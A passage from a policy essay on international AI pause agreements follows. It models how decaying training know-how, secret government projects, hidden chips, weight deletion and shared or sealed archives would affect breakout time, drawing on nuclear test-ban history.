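As before, p is the share that lasts, and λ is now the fraction of the remaining productivity that survives each month. If nothing lasts (p = 0), forgetting cancels the growth in computing when λ is 2^(−1/12), or about 0.944. At that rate, researchers would become 5.6% less productive every month, halving their productivity each year. The follower's catch-up time would then stay at 12 months for as long as the forgetting continued.

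That is faster than the better measurements suggest. Lockheed lost about 4% of its experience a month, but labour per plane rose less than proportionally to that loss, so productivity would fall by only about 2.5% a month. That would offset less than half of the growth in research capacity. The rates of loss estimated for the Liberty shipyards in 1990 would be fast enough, but those estimates were probably too high.

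Some know-how also lasts. The table shows what happens if half of it lasts and the rest fades at the 5.6% rate. The calculation assumes that the follower's productivity stays at the reduced level during the breakout and that the follower can still learn from the leader's work as easily as before.

| Month of the pause | Catch-up time in Gan's model | If half the know-how fades | If all of it fades |
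|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 12.0 months | 12.0 months |
| 6 | 10.3 | 11.0 | 12.0 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 10.0 | 12.0 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 8.8 | 12.0 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 7.6 | 12.0 |

With half the know-how fading, the agreement could last until about month 28 instead of month 18.9. The benefit has a limit, because computing keeps doubling after the perishable part has gone. However fast that part fades, the most that forgetting can postpone any given catch-up time is:

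extra months = 12 × log₂(1 ÷ p)

The figure is 12 months if half the know-how lasts, 24 months if a quarter lasts, and 40 months if only a tenth does. Forgetting could therefore help an agreement survive for a few more years, but it couldn't make up for decades of growth in computing.

Lost know-how would slow the violator, but it would also slow the leader's response. Gan assumes that the leader can restart immediately after discovering a violation. If restarting takes one month, the agreement can last only until month 14.8, and if it takes two, until month 10.9. With a two-month restart in the half-fading example, the agreement can last until about month 17.5, slightly less time than if nobody had forgotten anything.

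Slower growth in computing would make forgetting more important. If computing power doubled every two years instead of every six months, research capacity would double every four years, and a productivity loss of 1.4% a month would cancel that growth. Forgetting at the Lockheed rate would exceed 1.4% a month for a while, so catch-up times would rise. Fading know-how could therefore noticeably lengthen breakout time under an agreement that also held down the number of chips, but it probably couldn't under one that let companies keep building data centres as fast as they do now.

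### Open breakouts and secret projects

All these estimates concern a team that obeyed the pause and then had to start again. A government that trains secretly throughout the pause can keep its team in practice, but a shortage of chips and the need to avoid discovery hold it back.

The AI Futures Project seems to have modelled such projects in more detail than anyone else. Astral Codex Ten reports its estimate that a project using the unmonitored chips would need more than ten years. That estimate is based mostly on computing power. The list of suggestions for further research in the AI Futures Project's *Plan A* gives a best guess that a tenfold cut in research computing makes an intelligence explosion, the feedback loop of AI improving AI, six times slower, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8 times.

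A comment on behalf of the Plan A team, under Mowshowitz's *Introduction For and Reactions To Plan A* (2026), says that a secret project would have about 30 times less computing than the leading companies had before the deal. If the same relationship holds over a factor of 30, the slowdown is:

6^(log₁₀ 30) ≈ 14

Even a secret team that had lost no skill could then take about 14 years to complete an intelligence explosion that would otherwise take one year. Using the ends of the 80% range gives 6 to 22 years.

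The number of hidden chips is also uncertain. According to the project's estimate, quoted in the discussion under the list of suggestions, a competent Chinese effort starting a year before the deal could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median is equivalent to 1.5 million H100s, before allowing for the chance that someone finds them later. Past smuggling suggests that diversion on roughly this scale is possible. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. But those smugglers were evading American export controls and didn't have to hide a working data centre from inspectors for ten years.

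The Plan A team estimates around a 10% chance that a secret project would reach AI on the level of top experts, undetected, before 2040. The AI Futures Project says that its members had "different intuitions" about secret projects and that it still has "substantial uncertainty". It says most of its uncertainty about the effect of having less computing power comes from not knowing how fast software is improving now. It also lists as open questions whether governments could prevent the theft of model weights and how much a secret project could gain by training on the outputs of stronger models. If a secret project did reach top-expert AI, superintelligence could follow soon after. *A Short Summary of AI 2040* quotes the scenario's default path, in which the gap is two months.

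Even a fraction of the median stock would be enough for serious practice. At 10^15 useful operations a second per chip, 100,000 hidden H100s could repeat a run of Grok 4's size in about two months. If frontier runs had grown before the deal, the secret team's runs might be 30 times smaller than the last open ones, but that gap is much smaller than the factor of 500 between Grok 4 and the ceiling in the MIRI draft.

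The team would probably lose some know-how to secrecy, because it couldn't hire openly or ask outsiders for help with a strange fault. Under Plan A, it could at least read what the open companies published.

Open collapse of the deal may be the bigger danger. The Plan A team thinks there is about a 50% chance that the deal will dissolve or significantly degrade before 2040, five times its estimate for a successful secret project. Either government could then use its full stock of chips. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson calculates that computing power under Plan A would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. Assuming that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion five times faster, an explosion after a collapse in 2033 would be about 25 times as fast as it would have been without the build-up. After a collapse in 2040, it would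 be about 600 times as fast, so an explosion that would have taken a year could be over in a day.

With that much computing power, the main training run would be a small part of breakout time, and any weeks people needed to relearn their jobs could make up most of the delay. This is more likely if the deal collapses while the best available AI is still well below the level of top human experts.

The AI Futures Project would deal with a collapse by making chips slower to replace than know-how again. China's new data centres would be in Canada and America's in Mongolia, where the rival country could quickly seize them. The owner would destroy its chips rather than let them be seized. If this worked, both countries would have to replace most of their computing hardware before they could train anything large, and their engineers could retrain in the meantime.

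A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement suggests delaying a breakout by dismantling much of the chip stock and the factories that make chips, and dispersing the factories' teams "so institutional knowledge is lost". The commenter guesses that rebuilding the industry and training a cutting-edge model would then take 10 to 20 years. Most of that delay would come from rebuilding the chip industry rather than relearning how to train AI, and the effects of lost skill and lost equipment in that industry are hard to separate.

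The project's reply describes a secret group with 100,000 chips that keeps improving its algorithms while everyone else has stopped. After ten years, the group might need 10 or 100 times less computing for the same result and be only a few years from automating AI research. The commenter doubts that such a group could last, because spies would probably find it and AI chips may wear out after about five years of heavy use. The group would then need a steady supply of replacements from an industry that no longer existed.

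A state could also combine the two routes, much as Germany did with submarines. It could keep a few hundred people in practice on a hidden cluster, then put them in charge of seized data centres. After a ten-year pause, such a team might perform about as well as the intact team in the two-year example and have a model in nine months instead of 15. Inspectors who had relied on the extra six months would probably discover their mistake only after the state had seized the data centres.

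## Should an agreement preserve the know-how or let it decay?

If letting the know-how decay for ten years would add about eight months to a breakout from a working data centre, the governments negotiating a pause have to decide whether they want that delay. It would give everyone else more time to respond. But the governments may later need the know-how themselves to inspect each other, respond to a violation or resume training safely. They could also share it so that no country gains an advantage by having it.

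### Letting it decay

Eight extra months would raise the best guess for breakout time above the one year that the Iran deal aimed for, without governments having to find any more chips. A team relearning its job may also be easier to catch, because it has to recruit people and repeat failed runs on a large cluster.

The MIRI draft comes closest to this position, though its research limits target new knowledge rather than old. Scher and colleagues give three reasons for these limits. Steady progress would force inspectors to watch ever smaller chip clusters. Progress also sometimes jumps, as when the Transformer cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years' worth of ordinary progress. And researchers might find a different approach to AI that needs so little computing that counting chips would no longer help.

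Forgetting a training method should lengthen breakout time, just as learning a more efficient one shortens it, but the effect of forgetting is much smaller. A published discovery helps every potential violator at once, while forgetting protects an agreement only if all the capable teams forget. If unrestricted research kept cutting the computation needed threefold each year, the historical rate, the total reduction over ten years would be about 59,000-fold. Eight months of relearning is minor by comparison. To lengthen breakout time directly, the draft lets governments cap the number of AI chips made each year.

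Ritchie offers a fuller theory of how to make a loss permanent. He treats a nuclear weapons programme as a system of materials, skills, institutions and shared beliefs about what the weapons are for. A country that dismantles its warheads but keeps everything else is in what he calls weak decline, and can easily go back. In strong decline, the other parts of the system have gone too, and the country would have to reinvent the weapons, as the "uninvention" argument predicts. Ritchie accepts that a determined state could probably still do so, and thinks disarmament only needs to be adequately irreversible.

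His main example is the United States in the 1990s, when all four parts began to decline without anyone planning it. The armed forces no longer had a dedicated nuclear career track, the Pentagon abolished senior nuclear posts, experts left the laboratories, and factories closed. The government spent heavily to stop the decline, with mixed results. The Nevada test site ran training exercises and kept a list of retired staff it could call back, but a 2021 study that Ritchie cites found that the test teams had dispersed and most of the equipment had fallen into disuse. A retired Los Alamos official wrote that testing would "have to be reinvented, not simply resumed". That may be too gloomy, since the government estimated that it could carry out a simple test in less than a year.

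By Ritchie's standard, the MIRI draft would produce only weak decline. The chips and data centres would remain, companies would keep serving their models, and people would still want better ones. Ritchie warns that a civilian nuclear industry would preserve some weapons knowledge, and serving a large AI model is much closer to training one than running a power station is to building a warhead. In the draft, Scher and colleagues do try to change beliefs. They suggest in a footnote that governments could treat a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

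The September 2026 proposal to base a pause on breakout time would remove know-how more directly, by deleting the weights of at least GPT-6, Mythos and Fable 5.1. If someone later leaked a method that made training 20% more efficient, governments might also delete the strongest model still permitted and fall back on its predecessor.

Open models limit what deletion can achieve. According to the proposal, they are six to eight months behind the best closed ones, so deletion would set a violator back by at most that many months of progress at the pre-pause pace. Deletion would also be hard to verify. A frontier model fits on a few portable drives, and inspectors who watched a company wipe its servers couldn't be sure that nobody had kept a copy. American companies would lose more than Chinese ones, which have published many of their best models. Safety researchers would also lose the systems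 they most need to study.

### Preserving it

Inspectors need some of the know-how too. Under the MIRI draft, they would check that permitted runs used only approved methods, and might rerun a company's declared work to see whether the results matched. Anyone can compare a settings file with the approved list, but it takes experience to notice that a long "stability test" makes no sense unless the company is preparing for a much larger run. Former company engineers could do this work at first, but twenty years into a pause, most inspectors would have to be people who had learned the job during it.

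Governments might also want to preserve the know-how so they can resume training quickly if a rival violates the agreement. In Gan's model, a leader that needed two months to restart lost everything it had gained from its rival's forgetting. This argument matters less if governments plan to stop a violator instead of racing it. The MIRI draft relies on sanctions and, if they fail, on disrupting the violator's project, neither of which requires a training team on standby.

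The case for preserving know-how is stronger if the pause is meant to end, because skilled people would be needed to resume development. Scher and colleagues would lift the limits only after alignment researchers had built a record of solving problems over several years and governments had set up a cautious, globally monitored AI project. Barnett and Scher likewise hope a halt would give a more mature field time to develop AI safely.

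An inexperienced team is more dangerous when a training run works better than expected than when it fails, since most failed runs waste money and produce a bad model. Engineers who have never checked their predictions against a large run might build a model much more capable than they had prepared for, and might not recognise misbehaviour that their predecessors had seen many times. This risk is a reason to preserve skill at predicting, testing and securing models, but a much weaker reason to preserve skill at keeping 100,000 chips running.

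The rules for ending an agreement would also affect what companies preserve. Finke points out that if developers expect a pause to end on a fixed date, they will use the remaining time to prepare, and governments might have to tighten the limits to compensate. He still recommends a fixed period, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for relaxing the limits.

In an emergency, Finke would let a country leave with four months' notice. He imagines a country outside the agreement that has just obtained enough chips to catch up and is starting to build a data centre. Four months is about the fastest anyone has built one, so a signatory that gave notice at once could resume training by the time its rival was ready to begin. But if the signatory's engineers needed five months of retraining and couldn't start early, the rival would get a head start.

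### The price of the 1963 test ban

The United States once made preserving know-how part of the political bargain behind an arms agreement. American, Soviet and British negotiators agreed on the Partial Test Ban Treaty in July 1963, according to Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in outer space but left underground tests legal.

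Two Senate leaders asked President Kennedy to calm colleagues who feared the test ban treaty would weaken the country. In his *Letter to Senate Leaders Restating the Administration's Views* (1963), Kennedy promised to continue underground testing vigorously, stay ready to resume the banned tests, improve the detection of Soviet violations, and maintain strong laboratories that would go on developing weapons. *Overcoming Risks and Disadvantages of Test Ban Treaty* lists similar safeguards that Pentagon leaders wanted, including modern laboratories with first-rate scientists. Two weeks after Kennedy's letter, the Senate approved the treaty 80 to 19.

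The physicist Leo Szilard, whose work had helped start the American bomb programme, argued in a letter to a newspaper at the time that the treaty would probably hinder peace if the government carried out the underground tests it had promised. The United States then conducted roughly 700 more tests, about twice as many as before the treaty, so its weapons designers had little chance to lose their know-how.

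The laboratories later helped to block a complete ban. When President Carter tried to negotiate one in the late 1970s, the debate shifted from whether inspectors could detect Soviet cheating to whether American weapons would stay reliable without tests. In *Banning nuclear tests*, Kincade blames the administration's loss of nerve on this shift, doubts among scientists and vigorous lobbying. Harold Agnew, who then ran Los Alamos, later claimed that he and the director of Livermore had changed Carter's mind. In 1977 the Joint Chiefs of Staff also argued that a complete ban would make it even more important to keep the laboratories active.

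Pressure to resume testing can come from the military as well as from laboratories. Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet tests in August 1985 and extended the halt through 1986, but the Soviet military then forced him to resume them, according to *Decision to End US Nuclear Testing* (2019). Safeguards can also fail to win over sceptics. Ritchie describes six that President Clinton offered in 1997 in support of a treaty banning all tests, including well-equipped laboratories and a promise to consider withdrawing if an important warhead developed a serious fault. The Senate rejected the treaty in 1999.

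Szilard was right about the drawback of the safeguards, but the Senate probably would not have approved the 1963 treaty so easily without them. The laboratories' attitude also depended on what the government paid them to do. They accepted an end to testing once stockpile stewardship gave them other work. If a government paid an AI laboratory to stay ready to resume frontier training, its managers would have a reason to argue for resuming. Paying the same people to inspect other countries' data centres and study existing models would make their jobs depend on the pause continuing.

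### Holding it in common

Two rivals could also preserve the know-how together. Scher and colleagues want a globally monitored project before the limits are lifted, but governments could set one up earlier and allow very large training runs only there. It might employ a few hundred people from several countries, who would repeat old training recipes and teach inspectors. It wouldn't need to build models stronger than existing ones, which Scher and colleagues think nobody could yet do safely.

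The main difficulty with a shared training cluster is where to put it. The host country could seize the cluster and keep its own citizens working on it, and they would be among the few people with recent practice at training frontier AI. To discourage this, the partners could divide the work so that neither could easily continue alone. The International Space Station worked a little like this. The United States brought Russia in partly to keep Russian rocket engineers in civilian jobs, and each country came to depend on the other's equipment. But AI engineers who work side by side tend to learn each other's jobs, so the division might not last.

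Plan A would share know-how much more widely. In the interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox, Daniel Kokotajlo contrasts its openness with companies hoarding secrets to compete. Under the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040 transparency plan*, which sets out the details, nearly all frontier code and research would be public, while model weights and some of the data and settings would stay inside guarded data centres. Anyone could buy computing time in those data centres, watch the loss curves of runs in progress and experiment on half-trained models. Outsiders could therefore pick up some tacit knowledge too, as Collins's physicists did when they visited a laboratory with a working laser.

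This would keep the parties fairly level. A company would have less reason to race for a better algorithm if its competitors could copy it immediately, and researchers outside the leading companies could check whether a new method was safe. It would also inform secret projects. The plan gives rough guesses of the share of algorithmic progress that would leak under three arrangements:

- about 67% with full transparency
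- about 47% if researchers worked inside a security boundary but could go home, and auditors published censored reports
- about 14% if neither researchers nor auditors could leave or communicate with anyone outside

The AI Futures Project admits that it has no security experts, so its exact figures deserve little weight. But it's plausible that even the strictest arrangement would leak something, because a person can memorise an algorithm. The things least likely to leak are large collections of training tasks, software tailored to particular chips, and methods that work only at great scale. A secret team would get leaked methods more easily than experience in using them, but with enough hidden chips it could gain that experience too.

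The AI Futures Project accepts this because it worries more about bad regulation than about secret projects. Its main defence is to slow the discovery of new algorithms, so that there is less to leak. In its scenario, researchers see a way to build models that keep learning on the job, the kind of breakthrough it says would be "a huge gift" to any secret project. The debate over whether to pursue it takes place in public.

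The plan also has political drawbacks. According to the plan, the leading companies and much of the US government would probably oppose full transparency because it would give away their advantage. If companies couldn't keep the results private, they might also avoid safety tests that could embarrass them.

### When one side forgets faster

Decay could make an agreement less stable if it affected one side more than the other. After a ten-year pause, a country that had kept a team in practice might break out about six months sooner than its rival. Finke assumes that the United States leads China by seven months. That lead might almost double if only the Chinese teams dispersed, or mostly disappear if only the American teams did.

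The MIRI draft could produce such a difference without anyone cheating. Its exception for self-driving vehicles might let a country with a large car industry keep far more engineers practising their skills than its rival. The draft also allows lighter physical inspection of sensitive sites, including military ones. Something similar happened after nuclear testing stopped, when Russia kept making warheads and the United States closed factories.

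A government that believed, even mistakenly, that its engineers were dispersing faster than its rival's would have a reason to leave the agreement early, while it still had a team. The parties could reduce this risk by reporting how many engineers work on large permitted training runs and by opening any project above the normal ceiling to staff from both sides.

### What the instruments would do

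Governments don't have to make one choice for all know-how, because different policies affect different parts of it.

| Instrument | What it would keep | What would still fade | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed archive | Logs, code, settings, perhaps weights | Skill at using them | Someone keeps a private copy |
| Employment scheme | People, sometimes whole teams | Large-run skills, unless the job uses them | A team ready for a breakout |
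| Publication rules | Everything already public | Unpublished methods, as people leave | Research moves out of sight |
| List of approved methods | Old recipes in daily use | Skill at rescuing a run with a new method | A secret project finds something better |
| Supervised practice runs | Most large-run skills | Judgement about new designs | Shorter breakout time |
| Deleting models | Records and open models | Access to the strongest models | Undeclared copies |

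A sealed archive would hold the companies' training records in encrypted form. Governments could split the key among three holders, such as the United States, China and the agreement's technical body, so that any two could open the archive but none could do so alone. Cryptographers have known how to do this since 1979. In the simplest version, the key is the point where a secret straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each holder receives one other point on the line. Any two holders can draw the line through their points and find the key. A single holder learns nothing about the key, because a line through one point could cross the axis anywhere.

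If one country broke the agreement, the other could open the archive with the technical body's help. But a company might copy its records before handing them over. Staff would also have to open the archive occasionally to check that the old code still ran.

Employment schemes can preserve know-how or let it fade, depending on the work they fund. Scher and colleagues cite two precedents for paying experts to work where a government wants them. After the Second World War, the United States hired German rocket engineers, who went on building rockets. In the 1990s, the Moscow science centre instead funded civilian research. Ritchie judges that the American programmes in the former Soviet Union that directly eliminated weapons and materials did better than some of the others.

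Publication rules can slow the spread of new methods but can't withdraw those already known. Under a 1946 American law, information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it. In 1979 the government went to court to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an account of how the hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on the principle. Under the MIRI draft, researchers would also report accidental discoveries through a secure channel to the agreement's research division. Over twenty years, the division could build up the world's best collection of forbidden methods, which it would have to guard as carefully as model weights.

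A list of approved methods would make banned research easier to detect, because an unfamiliar method in a permitted run is evidence that somebody has been developing new methods. Every new engineer could also learn from the list which methods work. Both sides would have the same list, so it shouldn't favour either much.

Supervised practice runs would preserve the most skill and shorten breakout time the most. The Nevada exercises suggest that rehearsals without the real event may not be enough to maintain skill. Crews could run a full cluster on meaningless data to practise handling failures without producing a useful model. However, this would preserve the skills a violator most needs and teach inspectors and safety researchers little about how models behave. Governments that wanted expert inspectors and a long breakout time would do better to fund small runs and the study of existing models,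 and leave the largest clusters out of the exercises.
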